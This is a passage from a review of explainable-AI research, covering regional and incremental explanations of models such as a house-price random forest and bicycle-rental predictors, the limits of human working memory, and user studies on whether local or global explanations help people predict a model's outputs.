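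One test of the framework used models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. For a model made of boosted decision trees, one level of splits reduced the disagreement between individual curves and their regional average to 30% of its original value. Two levels reduced it to 12% and three to 4%. Results for a random forest and a neural network were almost the same.

However, three levels of splits can produce eight regions, and these models use ten features, so a reader may face 80 curves, many of which would be nearly identical. A split on working days helps explain the effect of the hour, because commuters ride in the morning and evening, but it also divides the curve for humidity, whose effect may not depend on the day.

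*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) avoids this duplication by giving each feature its own regions. In its bicycle model, the hour has separate curves for working days and days off, temperature has separate curves for night and day, and humidity has a single curve. The method, CALM, uses a complex model to find the regions and then fits the curves to the real data, so the curves themselves make the predictions.

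When each feature has its own regions, a few curves can describe many cases. With ten features and up to four curves each, a reader has at most 40 curves to learn. Each input uses one curve per feature, so the curves can combine in up to 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. A single tree would need a separate set of curves for each combination.

On 24 datasets, CALM added an average of about eight curves to a model with one curve per feature. In the regression datasets where boosted trees were more accurate than that simple model, CALM closed a median of 17% of the accuracy gap with one level of splits, 37% with two and 49% with three. The median number of interactions a reader had to follow rose with each added level, from 1.9 to 4.5 to 9.6.

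CALM's curves also seem easier to read than the usual alternative, heat maps that show two features at once. In a study, 25 participants correctly answered 54% of questions about the effect of the hour with the curves and 34% with heat maps. This evidence is weak because the study did not balance the order of the two formats or the choice of dataset.

### Gradual changes and sharp boundaries

All these methods work best when the model changes abruptly. Herbinger and colleagues (2023) tested linear model trees on a function that follows a different linear formula in each of four regions. SLIM and GUIDE recovered it with four regions. MOB and CTree tended to split on the wrong feature and needed more regions, but described the model less faithfully.

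They also tested a function in which the effect of one feature changes gradually with another:

f = x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃

with every feature between −1 and 1. A single linear formula captures everything except the last term, which accounts for 15% of the variation in f. Dividing the range of x₃ into k equal slices, each with its own formula, leaves 15%/k² unexplained. That is 3.75% for two regions and 0.06% for 16. The experiments came very close to these figures. With about two regions, SLIM's formulas explained 96.3% of the variation on new data, and with about 16 they explained 99.9%.

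Two regions are probably enough for most readers. Someone who needs the higher accuracy has to learn 64 numbers to describe a function that has three coefficients. For gradual interactions, Herbinger and colleagues (2023) suggest considering models that explicitly include pairs of features. Herbinger and colleagues (2026) allow feature pairs inside each region, which reduces the number of regions but requires the reader to understand surfaces as well as curves.

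Bo and colleagues acknowledge that more splits would give users more to learn. With five numbers per region, eight independent regions require 40 numbers and seven boundaries. Incremental explanations could reduce that total, depending on how many additions stay at zero.

A sharp boundary can also introduce changes into the explanation that are absent from the model's predictions. At 2,500 square feet, the incremental explanation switches to the large-house factors. For a 16-year-old house, this switch raises the contribution of living area by $300k and that of age by $12k but lowers the intercept by $371k, so the estimate drops by about $59k. The forest probably has no such drop, which appears in the explanation only because the fitting procedure doesn't require the two formulas to agree at the boundary.

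CALM has similar jumps, but they are real jumps in the predictions, because CALM makes the predictions itself. Moving the hour from 6 to 7 in the morning changes the prediction along the hour's own curve and also switches the curves for temperature and year. The switch adds 36 to 334 rentals, depending on the other features. CALM marks such points with dotted lines, and a feature that affects many others can have so many lines that its plot is hard to read.

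Boundaries may also move when the data change. CALM's developers refitted it five times on overlapping parts of each dataset. For 71% of features, all five versions had the same structure, including the features used to define the regions. For the other 29%, someone who had learned the regions from one version would have had to learn different regions for another.

Finally, a boundary on one feature is easy to apply but may not match the model's behaviour. If that behaviour changes where a combination of bathrooms and grade reaches some level, a tree has to approximate the slanted boundary with a series of steps, each of which adds regions. Bo and colleagues give "16 × bathrooms + 120 × grade < 697" as an example of a rule that a method with slanted boundaries could produce. One such rule might replace several steps, but a reader would have to do arithmetic to find out which explanation applies.

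## What people remember of local and global explanations

Two regional explanations of the house-price forest contain ten numbers and a boundary. To predict the forest's prices without looking at the explanations, a person has to remember all ten numbers and the feature and group of houses each one belongs to. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how much people can keep in mind at once, and a few experiments since 2020 have tested memory for explanations directly.

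### How much people can hold in mind

The best-known figure, seven, comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956). People can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and can sort tones, tastes or brightnesses into roughly as many categories. In one experiment Miller reviewed, listeners identified tones by number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones there were, their answers carried no more information than a perfect choice among six would. Miller suspected that the similarity between these limits was a coincidence, but he withheld judgment.

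People remember more when they can group items into meaningful units, called chunks. The string 911007101123 has twelve digits, but someone who recognizes 911, 007, 101 and 123 has only four things to remember. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Cowan drew on many kinds of experiment to argue that the limit is three to five chunks. The number also varies with the material. People can recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes, according to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains that psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the resource underlying these limits.

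By this standard, the five numbers of one global explanation are already at the upper end of what people can hold in short-term memory. But short-term memory lasts only about 15 to 20 seconds without rehearsal, according to the review *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*. What people still know after an hour of study comes mostly from long-term memory, which can store far more than four facts. So the limit does not cap the number of factors a person can learn. It matters more when the person uses them, but a linear explanation is still fairly easy to use, because the reader can multiply one value by its factor, add the result to a running total and move on to the next.

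Interactions are harder because the reader has to consider several features at once. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and three colleagues asked people to interpret charts of statistical interactions. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and with five-way interactions people did no better than chance. A tree of regional explanations can reach a four-way interaction after only a few splits. For example, the reader has to interpret one if the effect of temperature on bicycle rentals depends jointly on the hour, the type of day and the season.

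People who reach the limit may not notice that they have started to simplify. In a news release about the experiment, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may leave some variables out of the task and then decide wrongly. For example, someone who had learned separate factors for large houses could apply the small-house factors to every house.

People are also likely to remember the numbers but forget which houses each applies to. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and tested them on one word from each list. They made more errors with longer lists, but most errors were other words from the same list, and very few were words that weren't on it. The equivalent error with the regional explanations would be to remember both $16k and $57k per bathroom but not which applies to large houses. Oberauer tested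 memory over short periods, so the pattern may differ after an hour of practice.

### Measuring how demanding an explanation is

Counting factors is a crude way to measure how much a reader has to take in. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues counted visual chunks instead in *COGAM* (2020). They divided each curve in a chart at its turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three chunks. They gave one weight to a straight line, which has no turning points, and another to each bar in a bar chart, where a bar shows the factor for one feature.

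To find these weights, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as each studied and memorized one of 27 charts with 4, 8 or 12 features, then fitted a formula to the logarithm of the reading time. A straight line on its own graph added 1.8 times as much to this logarithm as one section of a curve, and a bar added 1.2 times as much. They suggest that people process several sections of a curve together. By these figures, one curve with four sections takes slightly less time to read than four bars. The formula explained only about a third of the variation in reading times, so it is a rough guide.

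In their main experiment, Abdul and colleagues compared three global explanations of house prices in Boston. One showed a bar for each feature, another showed a curve for each, and the third, COGAM, combined bars with a few smooth curves. Of the 1,858 people who tried to take part, 398 passed a chart-reading test. Each participant studied one explanation, knowing it would disappear, and then drew the curves on empty axes and set the lengths of the bars from memory. The researchers turned each person's answers into a model and compared its outputs with those of the original explanation.

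People read the combined explanation as quickly as the bars and recalled it as well. They took longer to read the explanation made only of curves and recalled it less accurately. But all three groups did equally well at matching unlabeled charts to features, averaging 3.16 correct answers out of 4, so many people could evidently recognize a chart that they could not redraw.

The ranking changed when people could see the explanation again. People with only curves were the most accurate at saying how much the price would change if one feature changed by a given amount, and people with only bars were the least accurate. The curves were therefore the most useful explanation to look at, even though people recalled them worst. This makes it risky to judge explanations by memory alone, or to choose a simple format for people who will always have the explanation in front of them.

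### Learning four types of explanation

Bo and colleagues tested memory for local and global explanations in the same experiment. They recruited participants online and screened them with questions about how to read and use the factors, which 160 people passed and 336 failed. Each participant saw only one type of explanation: global, regional, incremental or local. The incremental explanation gave base factors for houses under 2,500 square feet and a few additions for larger ones.

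All four groups first learned the global format, because it is the simplest. They then worked through 30 houses, drawn at random from a set of 50 small and 50 large ones. Each house took three pages.

1. Participants saw the features of the house but no factors. They estimated the explanation's output and the forest's price. They could type in any factors they remembered, and the software did the arithmetic.
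2. The explanation appeared with its factors and its estimate, and participants estimated the forest's price again.
3. Participants compared their answers with the forest's actual price.

After the last house, participants typed in the factors they remembered for houses in general, for small houses and for large houses. The median participant took 96 minutes. Everyone received £9, plus small bonuses for accurate predictions and recall.

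Bo and colleagues had written down the order in which they expected the groups to finish. The table lists each expected order from best to worst. The dollar figures are average errors.

| Test | Expected order | Result | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per house without the explanation | Global, incremental, regional, local | Global and incremental faster than regional and local | 46.8 against 55.7 seconds |
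| Estimating the explanation's output from memory | Global, incremental, regional, local | Incremental and regional better than global and local | $134.2k against $231.6k |
| Predicting the forest's price with the explanation in view | Local, regional, incremental, global | Local, regional and incremental about equal, global worse | $66.0k against $145.1k |
| Predicting the forest's price without the explanation | Global, regional and incremental equal, then local | Local, regional and incremental about equal, global worse | $172.6k against $270.1k |
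| Recalling the factors | Global, incremental, regional, local | Incremental better than global and local, but clearly so only for the intercept | $456k |

According to the paper's text and averages, the incremental and regional groups did better on the second test, but a summary table shows the global and local groups ahead.

People who had studied global explanations did worst once the explanation was out of view, although they had only five numbers to learn. People who had studied local ones came about $97k closer to the forest's price. This surprised Bo and colleagues, who had expected global explanations to be the easiest to remember and local ones the most useful to look at. Local explanations did help when people could see them, but so did regional and incremental ones.

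The local group fell behind only on large houses, which the paper calls special cases. The paper reports that the regional and incremental groups had an average error $104.6k lower on these houses, but it prints averages of $104.6k for those groups and $292.8k for the comparison group, a difference of $188.2k. It probably printed the difference in place of the first average, which should then be $188.2k. The printed comparison group also includes the global participants, although the text describes a comparison with local explanations only. The regional and incremental groups do seem to have had lower errors, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

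The paper also reports these differences as percentages, such as "16.5% lower error" for predictions without the explanation. These percentages are easy to misread because Bo and colleagues divided each difference by the average house price, $589.8k. The other groups' error was 36% lower than the global group's error of $270.1k. With the explanation in view, the reported figure is 13.4%, but the other groups' error was 55% lower than the global group's.

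### Why the global group did badly

The global explanation is less faithful to the forest than the other three, but this accounts for only part of the gap. With the explanation in view, participants could have copied its estimate. Judging by the faithfulness figures for small and large houses, always copying would have left them off by about $81k with the global explanation and $54k on average with the other three. The global group was off by $145.1k, so many of its members must have moved away from the explanation's estimate and made their predictions worse. The other groups were off by $66.0k, much closer to the error they would have had from copying.

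The global group may have lost confidence in their explanation because they repeatedly saw it fail to match the price the forest predicted. In interviews before the main experiment, several of the 14 students found it unrealistic that a bathroom would add the same amount to the price of every house. But in the main experiment, all four groups rated their explanations about equally helpful.

When participants worked without the explanation in front of them, their own errors mattered more than the explanation's. A participant who remembered the regional factors perfectly and used them correctly would have been off by about $60k, but the regional, incremental and local groups were off by an average of $172.6k. Even perfect use of the global explanation would have been much more accurate than any of the four groups. This suggests that, after an hour or more of practice, most people could not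 reproduce an explanation of five to ten numbers well enough to benefit fully from it, even with software to do the arithmetic.

It is also unclear how much of their success came from the explanations. Participants saw the forest's actual price after every house, so they could learn what typical houses cost without remembering any factors. This feedback may explain why the local group did so well, even though its members saw a different set of factors for each house and had no general formula to learn. Large houses vary more in price, so rough impressions from earlier examples would help less in pricing them, which fits the local group's weaker results on those houses. An additional group that received the same kind of feedback but no explanations would have shown how much people can learn from the prices alone.

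### What the recall test measured

The recall results support incremental explanations less than the summary "more memorable" suggests. For most factors, the groups did not differ significantly. The $456k advantage (95% confidence interval $271k to $641k) was only for the intercept. This difference is substantial, given that the intercept is −$1,040k in the global explanation. Even for the intercept, incremental explanations had no significant advantage over regional ones, although they contain eight numbers instead of ten.

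The test also treated the groups differently. Participants with local explanations were asked for the factors for all houses, for small houses and for large houses, which they had not been shown. They could only guess at a summary of the many explanations they had seen, so a poor answer does not show that they forgot anything. A fairer memory test would show them a house from the session and ask which factors its explanation had given.

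There may be a similar problem for the global group. Bo and colleagues list intercepts of −$1,040k for all houses, −$697k for small ones and −$1,660k for large ones. If they marked everyone's answers against the separate values for small and large houses, a participant who remembered the global explanation perfectly would still have been off by $343k for small houses and $620k for large ones. The paper describes the right answers as the factors of each explanation type, which would avoid this problem, but does not explain how they scored each question.

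Average errors also don't show the kind of mistake that Oberauer found. A participant in the regional group who remembered both intercepts but swapped them would be off by $963k on each. Someone who remembered neither and guessed a number in between would have a smaller average error. A clearer label for the boundary might be enough to help the first participant, while the second would need more practice or fewer numbers.

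People with incremental explanations answered as quickly as those with global ones and about nine seconds faster than the regional and local groups. In the interviews, one student had expected the extra additions to take more time, and others had thought that fewer numbers would be easier to remember. The measured times favour incremental explanations, but Bo and colleagues tested users only with two regions and four features.

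### Learning a second model from the first

People often have to learn about more than one model. A doctor may use one that predicts diabetes and another that predicts heart disease from the same patient data. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, extended the idea of incremental explanations to this situation. After someone has learned the factors for one prediction, the explanation describes how to change them for the other:

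new factor = scale × original factor

A penalty keeps as many scales as possible at 1, so the reader can reuse the corresponding factors unchanged. In one example, the factor for body mass index is about the same for heart disease as for diabetes. For heart disease, the factor for age is 1.6 times as large, and the factor for average blood sugar is 5.1 times smaller and has the opposite sign.

Wang and colleagues also removed the intercept, which they considered confusing for people without technical training. They measured each feature from its average, so the explanation starts with the average prediction and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature that is above or below average. This seems sensible, since Bo and colleagues' groups differed more clearly on the intercept than on any other number.

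A test of the method had 400 participants, who took a median of 71 minutes. Half the scenarios dealt with health risks and half with two sizes of airborne particles. Everyone made 20 predictions, some for an original task and some for a new one, and saw explanations of the original task. For the new task, one group saw no explanation, a second saw only the original factors, a third saw a separate set of factors made for the new task, and a fourth saw the original factors with their scales. As in the house-price experiment, participants first estimated with the factors hidden, then saw their group's explanation, if any, and then got feedback. At the end, they typed in the factors for both tasks.

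The group with scales gave the best estimates of the explanation's output and judged most accurately how much stronger or weaker each factor was in the new task. Both results support the idea that people learn related explanations better when they can see the relationship.

The results for recall are less clear. People who saw no explanation for the new task were worst at recalling its factors. According to the paper's text, people with scales recalled factors better than all the other groups, but its summary table lists the three groups with explanations as equal. By that table, people who saw only the original factors did as well as people who saw the new ones. They must have worked out the numbers they had never seen, probably from the feedback, so the recall score reflects inference as well as memory.

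The experiment also gives some evidence on whether learning a second explanation makes people remember the first less well. The group with no explanation for the new task had one set of factors to learn, while the group with separate explanations had two. For air pollution, the groups did not differ significantly in how well they recalled the original factors. For health risks, the statistical test found a difference between groups, although the summary table lists all four as equal.

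### When the link is harder than the explanation

In a second experiment, 222 people took a median of 70 minutes to work with models that predict the same thing from different features. One health model used high blood pressure and BMI, and another used weight and height. Wang and colleagues linked the models with a grid of numbers that converts the features or factors of one into those of the other. A person who knows the factor for BMI could use the grid to work out factors for weight and height.

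People with this grid understood the relationships between features better than people with two separate explanations. For health risks, though, the summary table lists the two groups as equal at recalling the new factors, and both did better than people with no explanation for the new model. The text again differs from the table, reporting significantly lower recall errors for the linked explanation.

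The grid takes effort to understand. In interviews with students, six of the 11 who used it found the relationships clear. Two others, who studied public administration and nursing, did not understand it at all, and another complained that it contained too many numbers. Some people found even the simpler scales complicated, and several preferred separate explanations because they were easier to follow.

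Wang and colleagues conclude that linked explanations help but add to cognitive load. Unlike Abdul and colleagues, who used reading times, they did not measure that load directly. Participants' ease-of-use ratings in the main experiments did not differ significantly between groups, so the main evidence for the added load comes from the interviews. The bonuses may also have encouraged participants to work harder than they would in everyday use, and Wang and colleagues expect people without such incentives to struggle more.

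A link reduces what the reader has to learn only if it is simpler than a second set of factors. If most scales are 1, the reader has only a few changes to remember. If every factor changes by a different amount, the reader has to learn as many numbers as in a second set, and also has to multiply. Incremental explanations have the same problem when few of the additions are zero.

### Memory after the session

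None of these experiments tested people again on a later day. People took the recall tests at the end of a session of about an hour or an hour and a half, or immediately after studying a chart. In the experiments for which Bo and colleagues and Abdul and colleagues report the number of applicants, most applicants failed the screening, so the results describe people who are fairly good with numbers or charts.

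Within those limits, learning two sets of factors instead of one did not make people worse at predicting the house-price forest's outputs, and probably made them better. There is no good evidence that people remember a global explanation better than two regional ones. There is also no fair measurement of how well they remember local explanations, because the participants who studied those were asked to recall something else.

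Testing people after a delay could change the ranking. They might remember one set of factors for a week but mix up two sets, or they might forget both sets but still remember that space is worth more in large houses. Bo and colleagues suggest that longer study might help people learn regional explanations, though perhaps less than it would help with incremental ones, because regional explanations are slightly more demanding.

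Researchers could test what people remember by explaining the same model with one, two, four, eight or 16 regional explanations and assigning people to these versions at random. Each person would practise for the same total time and take tests without feedback at the end of the session, the next day and a week later. Researchers should separately test recall of the boundaries, the factors and the region each factor belongs to, and should also have people make predictions for new houses. One group should see only houses and prices during practice, and another should study local explanations and later recall the ones they saw.

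Such an experiment would compare the benefit of more faithful explanations with the errors people make when they forget them. With more regions, the error of a perfectly remembered explanation should fall, but people would have more numbers to forget or confuse. Adding regions would probably improve their predictions up to some number and then make them worse. That number could be eight after an hour and two after a week, or people might do best with a single explanation as soon as they have to remember it overnight.

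## Whether local or global explanations help people predict a model

Remembering an explanation of a model is a different skill from predicting what the model will do, so researchers often test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its behavior.

The usual test is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person reasons about a changed input. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked people to change one feature so that the output would switch, while other researchers supply the changed input and ask for the new output. With a loan model, the forward task is to predict whether an applicant will get the loan, and the counterfactual task might be to find a change that turns a rejection into an approval.

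### Why the test needs a new input

A local explanation almost reveals the model's output for the input it explains. In the earlier example, multiplying and adding the factors for the small, old house gives a price within 1% of the forest's. People can do this without learning anything about other houses, so testing them on that house would measure their arithmetic.

To find out whether people have learned something general about the model, researchers have to test them on inputs that none of the local explanations described, and hide any explanations made for those inputs. If researchers show another house with its own local explanation, a person can again work out the answer from that explanation. A test with explanations shown is still useful for a loan officer who will always have one on screen.

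The scores also need a baseline, because people can predict some outputs without an explanation. If a model approves 80% of applicants, a person who always answers "approved" scores 80%. People can also guess a model's output from what they know about the world, since a good image classifier will probably label an obvious zebra correctly.

### Adding local explanations to global ones

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) found a large gain from local explanations. The researchers showed 40 images to 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, who had to predict whether a classifier's top answer would be "zebra". Everyone received basic facts about the classifier, some training images and three example predictions. One group got nothing more. Another also saw a global explanation, which showed how strongly six concepts, such as stripes and a savannah background,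 influenced the zebra score in general. The last group saw the global explanation and, for each test image, a local one showing how strongly the same concepts influenced that image's score.

| Images | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 69% | 65% | 82% |
| Classifier right | 66% | 66% | 84% |
| Classifier wrong | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| People disagreed about the right label | 65% | 58% | 72% |

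The global explanation alone did not help and may have hurt slightly. Adding local explanations raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but the gain on images the classifier got wrong was small and not statistically significant. The breakdown does not quite match the totals. Weighted by the number of images, its rows average 66%, 65% and 78%, so the group with both explanations is still clearly ahead.

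This result does not show that local explanations beat global ones, because no group saw only local explanations. The best group also saw an explanation of the image it had to judge, and people could infer something about the output from the concept scores. For a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the scores were zero and the classifier did not answer "zebra". Someone who noticed this pattern could do well without knowing how the classifier weighs stripes against body shape. Schrouff and colleagues call their design "inherently local" and add that many of the images were edge cases, for which a description of typical zebras probably helps least.

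Some participants did use both kinds. They gave a concept's local score more weight if the concept also mattered globally.

### Rules from a decision tree

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared local and global explanations more directly, using small decision trees that predict heart disease. The local explanation gave the rule for one patient, who had a high risk because of an unhealthy body mass index and heavy drinking. The global explanation listed every rule that leads to a high risk and then named the one this patient met, so it included the local explanation.

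The analysis covered 49 people recruited online. Each saw both types of explanation, once with a simpler tree and once with a more complex one. The trees had six to ten endpoints. Participants rated the explanations, here on a scale from 0 to 1, and marked the features they thought were important to the model.

| | Local, simpler tree | Local, complex tree | Global, simpler tree | Global, complex tree |
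|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated understanding | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rated as too wordy | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Features marked wrongly | 7% | 13% | 19% | 30% |

People found the global explanations much wordier and made more mistakes with them, but their ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the two kinds. The mistakes are hard to compare because people had to mark every feature in the tree for a global explanation, but only the features on one path for a local one. Someone could mark one path correctly without knowing what the tree predicts for inputs that follow other paths.

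For the understanding rating, participants reported whether they knew how the model would behave for another patient. Nobody checked whether they did, so the experiment measures how people read explanations and how confident they feel, but not whether they can predict the model.

Sivaprasad and colleagues report that most participants preferred global explanations. They grouped participants by their ratings and scores. A group of 16 strongly preferred global explanations, a group of 22 rated them highest by only a small margin, and the other 11 participants rated local explanations highest. Preferring global explanations did not guarantee that participants could pick out the right features.

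### Feeling that one understands

People often believe they understand how something such as a bicycle works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion in people who had studied SHAP values in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021).

The model was a random forest that predicted a borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with each cell coloured by its SHAP value. They could load other requests or make up their own. The seven features allow 384 different combinations, so one screen showed at most 4% of them, with up to 112 SHAP values. Participants rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

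| Stage | 107 people online | 40 people with a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| Explored SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Wrote down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Took a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Saw their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked for the predicted risk of a loan request, with five ranges to choose from, and two asked which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk. Random guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The online group averaged 2.66 and the moderated group 2.85, so people had learned only a little.

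Participants' confidence did not fall significantly when they took the test, but it did when they saw the results. Online participants then rated their understanding lower than before they saw any SHAP values. The moderated group had already lost confidence when they tried to write down how the model works. They spent far longer on the tasks, which may have made them notice gaps in their understanding.

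Online ratings of how well people understood the model rose from 4.33 to 4.75, so a company that relied only on those ratings would have concluded that the SHAP values worked. Chromik and colleagues did not test people before showing them the SHAP values, so people may have done slightly better than guessing partly because they had seen the predictions.

### Knowing when an explanation applies

In their user study of anchors, which are rules that almost determine a model's prediction, Ribeiro and colleagues let participants answer "I don't know" so that they could avoid mistakes when unsure. The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. They looked through ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. Before and after each explanation, they predicted the model's output for ten random new inputs, answering only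 when they felt very confident.

The next table shows how often they answered and how often those answers were right, for a model that predicts income and one that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend.

| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: right when answered | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: right when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
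| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

After one explanation of the income model, people shown a LIME explanation were right about roughly 61% of all the cases they saw and wrong about 28%. People shown an anchor were right about 43% and wrong about none. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A doctor might prefer the anchor, while someone who wants a rough idea of the model might accept more mistakes to get more correct answers.

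Anchor users were not more accurate in every comparison, as LIME users did slightly better on the questions they answered after seeing two explanations of the income model. For the reoffending model, however, LIME users' accuracy fell from 98% to 73% after the second explanation, although they answered more often. They may have applied LIME's weights to people the explanations did not fit. Anchor users also took less time per prediction.

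Anchors leave much of the model unexplained, and the participants seemed to realize this. In a computer simulation of a user, a randomly chosen anchor for a boosted-tree model of reoffending covered 4.8% of new cases on average, and ten well-chosen anchors covered about half. Two explanations are therefore enough to test whether people apply a rule only where it holds, but too few to teach them the whole model.

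Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, got a different ranking when they required people to answer for every input. LIME improved people's forward simulation accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage points, while anchors gave no clear improvement. The two results are compatible because a narrow, reliable rule works well when people can decline the cases outside it, and less well when they have to guess.

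### When the explanation is partly wrong

All these tests assume that the explanation describes the model reasonably well. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct the explanations were. They generated random zigzag curves and added a peak to some and a valley to others. A simulated classifier put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. A heat map marked the place that decided the class, without showing whether it was a peak or a valley. Because the random zigzags looked much like the added peaks and valleys, people needed the heat map to know where to look.

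Each of the 200 participants saw heat maps that overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 others without feedback. Every test curve had its own heat map, so participants did not have to remember any explanation, but they had to work out one rule for all curves from many local explanations.

| Overlap with the true place | Average accuracy | Said they understood how the AI works |
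|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but the difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret. Reducing overlap further, from 70% to 55%, made no meaningful difference, probably because accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Scores varied widely between participants, which the averages don't show. With perfect heat maps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of the answers right, while many others stayed near 50%. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right. Many people therefore did not learn a simple rule after 20 examples, even with fully correct local explanations.

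Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 could describe the rule correctly afterwards. The others may have learned to recognize the right shapes without being able to describe the pattern. Self-ratings were again a poor guide to accuracy, and were related to it only in the group with perfect heat maps. In the two groups with the worst heat maps, nearly four in ten people said they understood the AI, although their predictions were barely better than guessing.

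Baer and colleagues did not include a group without heat maps, so it is unclear whether the less accurate heat maps misled people or gave them too little information.

### Using an explanation from memory

Rawshan and colleagues compared two kinds of global explanation, rules and weights. Their experiment shows how much can depend on whether people can see the explanation, though it does not compare global explanations with local ones. A neural network used six features to classify wines by quality or mushrooms by whether they are edible. The 340 participants learned from a small decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of both. The test inputs were evenly split between the two outputs, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the test inputs.

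People correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs when they could see the tree, and 63.9% of both when they couldn't. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. When predicting wine outputs from memory, people who had learned the weights scored 72.3%, better than those who had learned the tree's rules. For mushrooms with the explanation in view, people with the weights did worse than those with the rules, scoring 65.6%.

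Interviews and think-aloud sessions with 24 students suggest why trees are harder to remember. To follow a tree from memory, a person has to recall the feature, the threshold and where to go next at each step, so three steps and a final answer involve ten pieces of information. Someone who recalls each piece 95% of the time will recall all ten only about 60% of the time. With weights, many students just remembered which features counted for or against an outcome, and a person who forgets one of those can still use the rest.

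The paper turns these strategies into a cognitive model called CoXAM, a computer simulation of a person who learns from explanations. It gives each remembered fact a strength of

ln( Σ 1/√t ) − mismatches + noise

where the sum runs over the earlier times the person used the fact, and t is the time since each use. "Mismatches" counts how far the fact differs from what the person is looking for. The person recalls the fact only if its strength exceeds a threshold. One use four seconds ago counts as much as five uses 100 seconds ago. The simulated person then chooses the strategy with the highest value of

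chance of a correct prediction − γ × time needed

where γ is the cost of spending more time. A person in a hurry may therefore choose a quick strategy that is slightly less accurate.

Across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation type and visibility, CoXAM's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 for forward simulation and 0.72 for counterfactual simulation. These correlations are evidence that the strategies are plausible, but weaker evidence that CoXAM could predict the result of a new experiment, because the researchers had fitted its settings to the same participants.

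People did worse on the counterfactual task. For wine, they switched the network's output in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with rules. For mushrooms, there was no significant difference between the two. A counterfactual task is harder because the person has to choose both a feature and the size of the change, and because an explanation that gives the right output for 90% of inputs can still be wrong about where the output switches. In CoXAM's simulations, larger changes succeeded more often, which suggests that the boundaries in the explanations often differed from the network's.

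The result for weights has another possible explanation. Participants saw the network's actual output after every forward prediction, so they could learn from the cases as well as from the weights. For mushrooms, they also did only modestly better than guessing when they could see the weights, so hiding the weights could not make their predictions much worse.

### Why the results conflict

Researchers often use the word "understanding" for different abilities. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers with user experiments and identified three abilities: predicting the model's output, finding the right answer oneself and recognizing the model's mistakes. They argue that an explanation alone can help people predict the output, but can help with the other two only if people also have relevant knowledge of the task. A doctor who knows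 that smoking matters, for example, can suspect a mistake on seeing that a model ignores a patient's smoking.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments with 3,800 participants for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. People were best at predicting the apartment prices a linear model would give when they could see its factors and it used two features instead of eight. But seeing the factors made them worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, possibly because they had too much information to attend to.

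The model's complexity also affects which type of explanation can help. A global explanation of a linear model can be exact, so local explanations add nothing about how it behaves. For an image classifier, six global concept scores leave out most of what determines its answer, so a local explanation can add much more. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity, but they compared only trees of two and three levels, and lists of three and six weights.

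Participants also need enough examples to generalize from. The curves in the experiment by Baer and colleagues all followed one rule, and the group with perfect heat maps was predicting better than chance after seven practice trials. A model that behaves differently in ten equally common regions would require more practice. Twenty random examples would miss about one of those regions and include only a few from most of the others. If people then fail to predict the model, the reason may be that they saw too few explanations, even if the explanations were good.

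Despite these differences, several experiments show that people's ratings of their own understanding cannot replace a test. There is also fairly good evidence that a local explanation helps people predict the output for the input it describes. Local explanations helped with both the zebra images and the house prices, although regional explanations helped about as much with the house prices.

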